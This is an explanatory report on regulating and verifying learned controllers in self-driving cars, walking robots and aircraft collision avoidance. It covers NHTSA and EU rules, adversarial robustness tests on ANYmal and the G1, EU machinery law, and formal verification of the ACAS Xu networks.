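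NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars and tests to measure them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency will first ask for comments and hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term. The plan follows incidents involving school buses, emergency crews and construction zones. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. NHTSA is also removing rules written for human drivers, and in June it proposed to drop the requirement that driverless vehicles have a brake pedal.

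Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants objective tests so that manufacturers can be certain whether a vehicle complies. Such tests would require much less judgement than assessing a safety case. But a developer can train a policy on a published test until it passes, and the pass would then be weak evidence of how the policy behaves in slightly different situations. Varying the test's details and keeping some of them secret would help.

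The agency might not rely on tests alone. In October 2026, it gave a UN working group a list of potential chapters that included behavioural competencies, safety cases, safety management and work zones, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

China's mandatory national standard for automated driving takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that an automated system must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. If a person may be prompted to take over, the car must monitor whether they are able to, and carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if they do not respond. China's representative at the UN said the national rules are based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. NHTSA will probably still be writing its own binding requirements when the Chinese standard takes effect.

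### Altered inputs in each document

The table lists each document's status in December 2026, how it treats deliberately altered inputs, and what evidence it calls for.

| Document | Status | Deliberately altered inputs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Not covered | Failure-rate targets for hardware; analysis and tests for software |
| ISO 21448 | Full standard, 2022 | Outside its scope | Analysis, tests and statistics |
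| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Partly, under robustness | Tests and argument |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Through the safety case | Argument with supporting evidence |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published 2021 | Covered if the threat analysis identifies them | Risk analysis and tests |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force since 2021 | Some, such as false satellite-navigation messages | Audit, risk analysis and tests |
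| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended March 2026 | In the hazard analysis; physical tests cover sensor malfunction | Numerical limits on driving, supported by tests and argument |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Regulation 185 due in January 2027; global text adopted June 2026 | No fixed test; left to the safety case | Argument, audits and tests |
| ISO/PAS 34506 | Published November 2026 | Not covered | Evidence that a simulator is credible |
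| US federal rules for automated driving | In preparation | No requirement yet | Objective tests planned |
| China's national standard | Takes effect July 2027 | Not among the reported requirements | Comparison with an attentive driver |

### The dispute over learning from public roads

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that European approval never resolves the uncertainty about how these cars will behave. Regulators instead limit where the cars may drive, test the whole system, and keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the cars are on sale. In Eriksson's view, this turns members of the public into subjects of an experiment that continues on the road.

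The EU regulation supports much of this description. A manufacturer that departs from the standard scenario limits must back its own safety measures with in-service monitoring data, much of which can exist only after approval. The death-rate target is also impossible to confirm in advance.

The limit on registrations reduces the risk but does not remove it. A fleet of 1,500 taxis running day and night would drive for 13 million hours a year. If the taxis exactly met the suggested target, they would still be involved in about 1.3 deaths a year. If they were ten times as dangerous, there would be about 13, and the authorities would probably notice within months, after several people had died.

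Regulators argue for testing the whole vehicle because a proof about one component can miss failures in how the components work together. A policy might be certified for errors of up to 5 cm and still cause a crash because the brakes respond later than its designers assumed. One component can also compensate for another's failure, as in the CARLA experiment described earlier, where printed patterns misled the network but other software kept the car from steering left. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to analyse how the driving system interacts with the brakes and steering.

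This is a good reason to test whole vehicles, but not to leave out component proofs. A proof over a stated range can rule out rare failures that a short track test would probably miss. Requiring both would answer part of Eriksson's criticism, but it would not end the experiment, because a proof cannot show how often real conditions fall outside the range.

Authorities that rely on learning from vehicles already on the road also need good information about them. Antonio Avenoso heads the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (2026), he argues that the EU has removed many of the limits on systems that steer and overtake under a driver's supervision without a matching change in how it monitors safety. Cars with these systems come under separate rules and are not subject to a limit of 1,500 a year.

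## Walking robots and machine safety law

A two-legged robot always depends on its controller because it has to keep balancing even while standing still, whereas a driverless taxi can stop and stay upright with everything switched off. Several companies now train walking robots' controllers by reinforcement learning. In the EU, their robots come under machinery law instead of vehicle approval.

### Training in randomised simulators

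A typical walking policy receives the robot's tilt, its joint angles and speeds, and a target walking speed. About fifty times a second, it outputs a target angle for each joint, and simple motor controllers turn these angles into torques. Learning this on real hardware would involve an enormous number of falls, so engineers train the policy in a simulator.

No simulator matches the real robot exactly, so engineers use *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator draws each simulated robot's physical values at random from set ranges. One robot might walk on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4, carry 3 kg of extra mass and respond to commands after 10 milliseconds. The next might have friction of 0.9, no extra mass and a delay of 25 milliseconds. The policy has to make the robot walk acceptably in all these conditions. If the real robot's values fall within the ranges, the policy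 will often work on it without further training.

Training in randomly varied simulations makes a policy robust to many conditions but doesn't prove that it will work in any of them. Training raises the average reward, which barely drops if the policy falls in one simulated world out of ten thousand. Random draws also rarely produce the worst sequence of events. Suppose a robot falls only if ten pushes in a row each come from a particular quarter of all directions. Random pushes would do this about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576), while an attacker who knows the pattern could do it every time.

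*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes a way to simulate more than the variations engineers thought to include. In each episode, a neural network with new random weights adds errors to the simulated joint torques. These errors depend on what the robot is doing, so they can imitate physical effects that the simulator has no setting for. But they are still generated at random, so the worst case may never come up.

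Other researchers try to make the simulator more accurate. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) statistically compares data from a real four-legged robot with data from its simulation, then uses a search program to adjust the simulation's unknown physical values so that the two match more closely. With policies trained this way, the robot ran at over 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of its standard controller.

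### Learned walking in commercial robots

That robot, Spot, is made by the American company Boston Dynamics and used for industrial inspection. Its earlier software calculated dozens of possible step sequences in under a millisecond and picked the one with the highest score. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that a learned policy has replaced the part of this strategy that was harder to program. A conventional controller, based on a physical model of the robot, still does the rest.

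The company trained the policy in more than a million simulations with random stairs, terrain and friction. It then tested the policy on a fleet of robots that together run for over 2,000 hours a week. If a robot falls and engineers can reproduce the fall in simulation, they add it to the training or evaluation set.

Testing on this scale can measure the rate of falls well because falls are common. The earlier controller averaged hundreds of hours between falls. At one fall per 500 hours, the fleet would record about four a week, and engineers would probably notice within a month if a new policy doubled that rate. Injuries are much rarer, so the same fleet could not measure their rate.

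Agility Robotics, also American, makes Digit, a humanoid that moves goods in warehouses and factories. Its *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a control network with fewer than a million parameters, trained only in simulation, for decades of simulated time over three or four real days. According to NVIDIA, whose simulator Agility uses for training, the company also runs the policy in a second simulator with different contact physics. This can reveal a policy that relies on one simulator's errors in modeling how feet meet the floor.

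Boston Dynamics (2025) announced a shared reinforcement learning programme for its humanoid, Atlas. Deep Robotics, a Chinese maker of four-legged robots, publishes a reinforcement learning framework for its machines. *PACE* (2026), a study of robust walking, cites this framework. The published training code does not show what software the company installs in the robots it sells.

None of these accounts mentions a robustness certificate, and current methods could hardly provide one. CAROL, the certified training method described earlier, could not give a good guarantee for a simulated four-legged robot over ten decision steps, which last a fifth of a second at fifty decisions a second.

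### Training an attacker against a real robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for small disturbances that would topple ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They mainly tested a policy that had rarely failed in the field. The winning team had used it to walk robots through caves and tunnels in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

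The attacker could change three things, within limits based on the researchers' field experience:

| What the attacker changed | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Walking command | 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction, and 0.5 radians per second of turning |
| The robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3° about each axis |
| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.5 kg |

Each change could grow or shrink by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. A further training penalty favoured smooth attacks, because real sensor errors do not keep jumping between extremes.

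The attacker was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, as in the benchmark experiments described earlier, but with a different reward. It lost points for every step the robot stayed up and gained points for tilting it, shaking it or overloading its joints. When Shi and colleagues instead gave the attacker the negative of the walking policy's reward, it did not learn to make the robot fall. That reward pushed it towards making the robot walk badly, for example by missing its target speed. An attack that minimises the walking policy's reward can therefore miss the failures that matter most for safety.

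No single kind of change within these limits toppled the robot, but any two kinds combined did. In simulation, an attacker that could sense the terrain steered the robot to the edge of some stairs and then made it fall.

Shi and colleagues also compared the method with ordinary push tests on a simpler policy that could not sense the terrain. In 1,000 trials, four standard tests with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis never made the robot fall. An attacker with the same force limit made it fall every time.

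People were not much better than the standard tests at finding the weakness. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple a robot running the simple policy, using joysticks, and three succeeded. The fastest took four seconds on average, while an attacker limited to five changes a second and without access to the joint readings took 1.4 seconds.

### What carried over, and what retraining repaired

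For the test on the real ANYmal, the researchers changed only the commands and the orientation estimate, because they could not reproduce the forces accurately. The robot stayed up with orientation errors of up to 2°, both in simulation and in reality. With errors of up to 3°, it lost its balance in both, and the researchers halted the attack before the robot hit the ground.

Errors of this size are realistic. When ANYmal walked normally across a flat indoor floor, its orientation estimate was off by up to almost 3°, and errors grow on slippery or uneven ground. But the attack also required those errors to follow a particular sequence while the robot received harmful commands. Ordinary noise will seldom produce that combination, which fits the policy's good record in the field.

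Shi and colleagues then retrained the policy, giving it a 5% chance of meeting the attacker instead of random disturbances. New attackers could not topple the robot running the retrained policy, either in simulation or in the real world, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The policy's average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s. Most of the defended benchmark policies did worse when researchers trained new attackers against them.

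But retraining repairs only the weaknesses that an attacker has found. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately left sideways pushes out of a simple policy's training. The first attacker toppled it by pushing left. After retraining, a second attacker toppled it by pushing right. The policy resisted pushes from both sides better only after another round of retraining. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness. They also did not attack the main policy's 208 measurements of terrain height, which may be vulnerable too.

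Conventional controllers can have this problem too. In simulation, the same kind of attack toppled a Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, that was running a controller based on a physical model rather than a learned policy.

### Attacks and falls on humanoids

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) also applied the approach to the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 powered joints. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, they trained an attacker to change sensor readings, joint commands and motor strength. The attacker received a small penalty for every time step in which it attacked, so it learned to wait for moments when the robot was vulnerable. In one demonstration, it did nothing while the robot was on flat ground, then attacked as the robot started up some stairs.

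Policies trained with randomised physics succeeded in 94.4% of simulated tests under random disturbances but in none under the attacker, although both kinds of disturbance had the same limits. Policies trained against the attacker succeeded in 97.4% of tests under random disturbances and 95.7% under the attacker. The penalty for each attack mattered because training against an attacker that never stopped made the walking policy too cautious, and it performed worse in undisturbed conditions than one trained with random disturbances.

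The researchers also sent a real G1 over slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, 20 times each. The policy trained with randomised physics completed 64 of its 100 attempts, and the one trained against the attacker completed 90. There was no attacker in these tests, so the training also helped on ordinary rough ground. On stairs, successes rose from 9 in 20 to 17 in 20, but failing 3 times in 20 is still far too often for a staircase with people on it. The paper also doesn't report testing the finished policy against a newly trained attacker, which is how many earlier defences were found to be weak.

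Real falls often have several causes. *SafeFall* (2025) identifies six on humanoid hardware and gives examples of how they combine, such as sensor drift with a push, or a foot slipping during a control delay. The researchers combined up to three causes at a time in 81,920 simulated trajectories, which they used to train one network that predicts falls and another that reduces the damage. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) deals with broken motors on a four-legged robot. If two legs fail, the training no longer rewards the robot for keeping its body high and level, so it can learn to drag itself along.

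### When switching off is dangerous

When a factory arm does something dangerous, the usual safe response is to cut its power while brakes hold the joints. A robot that balances actively can fall over if it loses power. A rigid body balancing on a point behaves like an upside-down pendulum, and its lean grows exponentially. If the centre of mass is 1 m above the ground, a lean of 1° becomes about 11° within a second. A robot whose knees go limp collapses sooner and may fall on the person who pressed the emergency stop.

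Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company ran into this problem. An early safety system for Digit used a controller outside the robot, and if the two lost contact, Digit fell. The company has since given the robot a separate onboard safety computer that intervenes if the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a *category 1 stop*, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

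A category 1 stop works only if something keeps the robot balanced until it is stable. If the learned policy does the balancing, the emergency stop may depend on the component whose failure made it necessary. A separate program for sitting down would avoid this dependence, but it would have to work from any position the robot might be in, including halfway through a stumble.

Digit's safety computer meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Under ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, this level means less than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. The standard covers software through design and testing requirements, so the number does not apply directly to a learned policy, but it gives a sense of scale. Showing with 95% confidence that a learned balance policy meets the same limit would take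 3 million hours without a failure, or about 29 years for Boston Dynamics' test fleet at 2,000 hours a week.

Earlier versions of Agility's Digit robot worked behind physical barriers, so a fall could not hit anyone. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which can work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. Agility still intends it to keep a safe distance from people. If that distance is greater than the robot's height, a fall on the spot cannot reach anyone, so safety depends more on detecting people than on walking well.

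### Standards for arms, service robots and balancing robots

Existing robot standards leave a gap for walking robots in industrial workplaces. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and the cells they work in. ISO published a thorough revision in February 2025, which European standards bodies have since adopted (IBF Solutions, *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*). ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers service robots outside industry. According to a proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial workplaces. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively.

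ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap by covering industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text. The draft applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or shop. A second part will cover how customers install and use the robots.

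*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, reports that work on the standard began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years, which would put completion around mid-2028. The drafters want to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Manufacturers could then possibly use a robustness certificate as evidence, but they would be free to use something else.

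China may make some of its requirements mandatory. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry opened a consultation in December 2026 on plans for national humanoid robot standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. The consultation is about whether to start these projects, so binding technical limits are still some way off.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

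In Europe, a binding law will arrive before the new standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery, and manufacturers must comply from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). If a manufacturer follows an officially recognised European standard, its machine is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Until ISO 25785-1 or a similar standard has that status, makers of balancing robots will have to rely more on their own arguments that their machines meet the requirements.

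EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this Regulation, instead of the AI Act, has been the main EU law for AI in machinery since July 2026. The Commission still has to add detailed AI requirements to the Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change because workers can die or be seriously injured when AI that protects them fails.

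For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself and signs a declaration. A European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories for which an independent *notified body* must take part. This body can examine the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each machine.

Two of the six categories concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The other covers machines with such systems built in, and requires outside assessment only for those systems. The Regulation uses the term "safety component" only for parts that are sold separately and that a machine can work without. A walking policy built into a robot is not sold separately, and the robot cannot work without it. Only the category for built-in systems could therefore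 apply, and only if the policy is self-evolving and ensures a safety function.

### Whether a frozen policy is self-evolving

The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, which would exclude a frozen policy. Such a policy's behaviour changes during development, as any program's does, but the rule it applies stays fixed in use.

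Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for a broader reading. It reasons that a trained model's behaviour evolved during training and appears during operation, so most machine learning components in machinery will probably need to meet the stricter requirements. Intertek's industry would gain business from this reading, but the Regulation gives it some support. A seriously risky category belongs on the list for outside assessment if, among other reasons, suitable standards are lacking or methods for assessing a new technology's risks are uncertain. Both can be true of a frozen network, and the attacks on ANYmal and the G1 exploited weaknesses in frozen policies.

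The wording supports the narrow reading, because "self-evolving" would add almost nothing if every trained network qualified, but the law's purpose supports the broad one. The Commission's guide to the Regulation might settle the question, but only draft chapters have appeared, according to IBF Solutions. Until it is settled, a manufacturer that treats a frozen safety network as exempt takes a legal risk.

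Boston Dynamics retrains Spot's policy on recorded falls and sends customers the new version as a software update. The robot's behaviour evolves over several updates, but engineers choose each change, so "self-evolving" still seems a poor description. The Regulation's separate rules on "substantial modification" would not normally apply either, because they cover only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. After a few years, a robot could therefore be walking with a very different network, and on the narrow reading no outside body would have had to assess it.

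### Whether walking is a safety function

The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Walking meets the second condition, since a robot that walks badly may fall on someone. But a policy that only walks is probably not a safety function, because its purpose is to move the robot from one place to another rather than to protect against a risk. Similarly, the failure of a crane's hoist motor may be dangerous, but the motor is there to lift the load, and the brake that holds the load is the protective measure.

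The answer changes if an emergency stop relies on the same policy. Keeping the robot upright until it has sat down is then part of the protective measure, and if the policy fails, the robot could fall instead of stopping safely. A manufacturer could avoid this by using a separate controller for emergency stops. Recovery from a push is harder to classify, because it protects bystanders but is also part of ordinary walking.

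Digit 5's detection of people is the clearest case of a learned safety function, since its purpose is to prevent collisions. According to NVIDIA, Agility plans to have its safety software and AI components checked against several standards before a third party certifies them. On the narrow reading, the machine learning categories would not require an outside assessment of this network if it is frozen. On either reading, they would not cover a conventional balance controller like the one running on the Unitree A1 when attackers toppled the robot, even if an emergency stop depended on that controller.

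Whoever carries out the assessment, the Regulation requires control systems, where the risks call for it, to withstand foreseeable outside influences, including malicious attempts to create a hazard. It does not specify how large a sensor error or push the robot must tolerate. A recognised cybersecurity certificate can give a presumption of conformity for the parts of this requirement that it covers. Such a certificate might show that outsiders cannot alter the robot's orientation estimate, but the robot would still have to cope with errors that arise without tampering, such as the errors of nearly 3° in ANYmal's estimate.

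## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

No current method can prove that a learned controller will keep a robot upright for a minute. Researchers have proved much more about a set of neural networks that tell an aircraft when to turn, because each network has only five inputs and 300 units. Developers have tested verification tools on these networks since 2017.

### A table of Q-values for every encounter

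Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its planned successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also issue instructions to turn. Researchers flew it on a NASA aircraft in 2014.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how ACAS Xu chooses a turn. Once a second, the system picks one of five advisories: a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The choice depends on seven quantities. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speed of each aircraft. The other two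 are the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude and the previous advisory. A table lists a Q-value for each advisory in each situation, and the system picks the advisory with the highest value.

Engineers calculated this table by *dynamic programming*, which requires a model of how encounters develop. The model gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after advisory a in state s. The program starts from the end of an encounter, where it knows whether the aircraft have nearly collided, and works backwards:

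Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, the sum is over all next states, and the maximum is over the next advisory a′. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and 5 for a turn. If the chance of a near-collision in the next second is 3% when flying straight and 1% when turning, the Q-values are −30 for flying straight and −15 for turning, so the aircraft should turn.

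Dynamic programming calculates this policy's Q-values from known probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning would have to estimate them from experience. But once a neural network has learned to reproduce the table, it takes a state and returns a Q-value for each action, as many policies trained by reinforcement learning do. A verification program works only with the finished weights, so it doesn't matter how engineers obtained them. The ACAS Xu networks are also small, their mistakes could kill people, and the table provides correct answers to compare them with. For these reasons, they have become the most studied test of verifying a learned controller.

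### From two gigabytes to two megabytes

The raw table of Q-values takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing states where the Q-values vary smoothly, but the remaining 120 million states, with five Q-values each, still take up more than 2 GB. Older aircraft computers need a version smaller than about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

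Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce the table. The main difficulty was that a small error can change the advisory, because the best two Q-values are often close, as in the lane-keeping example. With an ordinary measure of error, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turns. The researchers then increased the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or the others look better, which raised this to 90–94%. Counting all advisories, the network disagreed with the table in 2.4 million states, or 2% of the total.

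Running the single network took 50 times as long as looking up the table. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. In 10 million simulated encounters, there were 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters with the final networks and 1.47 with the table. By this measure the networks were as safe as the table, but simulations cannot show how the networks behave in states that were not simulated.

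### Proving a property by splitting cases

*Complete* verification methods, given enough time, either prove a property or find an input that violates it. The approximate bounds described earlier can fail to do either. For the lane-keeping car, whose true offset x lies between 20 and 30 cm, straight-line bounds showed only that the Q-value for steering left is at least −4.24, which doesn't establish whether it ever falls below −4.1.

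The network in that example had two units, ReLU(x − 10) and ReLU(x − 26). The first is always on, meaning that its input is positive. The second switches on at 26 cm, so there are two cases:

1. If x is at most 26, the second unit is off and Q(left) = −1.4 − 0.1x. This is below −4.1 only if x is more than 27, which contradicts the assumption.
2. If x is at least 26, both units are on and Q(left) = −4.0 throughout.

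No reading violates the property, so the engineer has proved that it holds. For each combination of units being on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 such units could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to avoid most of these cases. Their program searches for an input that violates the property, as follows:

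1. It gives each unit two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and at first ignores the rule that connects them.
2. It uses the simplex method, a standard technique for linear equations and inequalities, to find values that satisfy everything else.
3. If a unit's two values break the ReLU rule, it corrects one of them and then repairs any equations this upsets.
4. If it has had to correct the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, with the unit on and with the unit off.
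5. Along the way it narrows the possible range of each value. A unit whose input must be positive, or must be negative, needs no split.

Any values the program finds that obey every rule are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues applied the program to 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights. Earlier complete methods had only worked on networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. In the ACAS Xu networks the lowest score marks the best advisory, whereas in the table the highest score does. The times below are totals for all the networks on which the program reached an answer.

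| | Situation | Required output | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 ran out of time | 110 |
| 2 | As in 1 | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead, flying towards the aircraft | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 |
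| 4 | Slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Ran out of time | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | False for 1 | 11 |
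| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 |

The networks failed property 2 because the property itself was faulty. They tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. Checking property 8 exposed a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

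Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4° of straight ahead and flying almost exactly towards the aircraft. The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's is at least 960. The proof covers every combination of values in these ranges, which testing could not do.

But at those speeds the aircraft meet in less than 0.93 seconds. A strong turn begun then moves the aircraft about 22 feet sideways, while a near mid-air collision usually means coming within 500 feet. The networks therefore provably advise a turn that comes too late to help. The property is useful because it rules out an absurd advisory, but avoiding the collision depends on what the networks advised during the previous minute.

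Katz and colleagues also checked robustness at five points by asking whether changing each scaled input by up to a given amount could alter the advisory. For one point, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 could do so, which took four hours. The same proof for changes of up to 0.01 took six seconds. At another point, they found a change within 0.05 that altered the advisory and proved that none existed within 0.025. These results are exact except for possible rounding errors, which the researchers limited but could not rule out.

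### From a single advisory to a whole encounter

Proving that aircraft stay apart requires combining the networks with a model of how aircraft move. The usual technique is *reachability analysis*. It starts with a set of possible states, calculates all the commands the network could give, then all the states that could follow one second later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a collision, the system is safe from every state in the starting set. But the sets tend to widen at each step, as the ranges in CAROL's certificates did, so researchers had mostly proved safety for small sets of starting states.

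Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from the collisions instead. They also rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, so that only a finite number of inputs had to be checked. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small groups. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5°, there are 1,267,200 groups.
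2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the turn in progress.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set, and keep the states in which they would have ordered that turn.
4. Repeat until no states remain, which proves the group unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where encounters begin.
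5. Replay any path to a collision without the rounding. If the collision disappears, round more finely and try again.

The model assumed conditions that favored the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even so, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred without the rounding.

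In one case, an aircraft flying at 140 feet per second met an intruder flying at 1,113. The networks issued a turn advisory as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. Since the networks issued the turn advisory as early as they could, a perfect copy of the table might have failed too.

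A second case is worse because the system caused the near-collision. The intruder was overtaking from behind, and the aircraft was already clear of its path. If both had flown straight, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. The networks commanded a series of right turns that brought them within 254 feet of each other. A system can reduce the total number of near-collisions in simulation and still cause new ones.

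The way the networks represent direction probably caused a third collision. The angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180° directly behind the aircraft. When the intruder crossed that point a few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions and with rounded inputs. One proof is for a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. The only speed range they report a proof for is 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft, faster than airliners cruise. That proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. They found another collision for speeds between 950 and 1,000.

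Some of these failures would have been hard to find by random testing. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, an average of 0.07 collisions occurred per 1.5 million simulations, or about one in 21 million. In 150 million such simulations, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

Forty-two of these networks had passed property 3, and the system still steered an aircraft into a collision. Even an exact proof about single advisories therefore does not establish that the whole system is safe. Bak and Tran tested an early prototype, so their result does not show that the version of ACAS Xu that standards bodies specified in 2020 has the same faults.

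### Safety Nets

Another approach is to store the correct answer for each mistake the network makes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built such systems at the German Aerospace Center in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They used two simplified open-source versions of ACAS X: HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

To build a Safety Net, engineers train networks to reproduce the advisories in the original table, then run them on every state in that table. Whenever a network gives the wrong advisory, they store the state and the correct advisory in a second, smaller table. In use, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest state in the original table and looks for that state in the second table. If the state is there, the system returns the stored advisory, and otherwise it uses the network.

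Machine learning engineers normally hold back some data to test whether a network works on new cases. Here the engineers trained and tested the network on the same states because, after rounding, the table already contains every possible input.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States in the original table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| States where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
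| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the table of errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that ACAS X would need as a table. HCAS is about 860 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. Both would fit on a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory. Computing an advisory takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, and the system needs only one advisory a second.

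That comparison overstates the saving, because HCAS and VCAS have much smaller tables than the full ACAS X. At four bytes per Q-value, their tables would take about 41 MiB and 1,250 MiB, so the Safety Nets are roughly nine and six times smaller, respectively. Because a Safety Net returns only the best advisory, a list of the best advisory for each state could replace it. At one byte per state, the list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than the Safety Nets take, and it would need no neural network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the errors more compactly would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the list. For HCAS, the networks alone are larger than the list.

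The method would be more valuable for the full ACAS Xu, where Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion states for each part of the system that has its own network. Nobody knows yet how many errors the networks would make at that size. When sensor readings are uncertain, the full system also adds up the Q-values of several possible states, weighted by probability. A Safety Net that stores only the best advisory does not contain the Q-values needed for this calculation.

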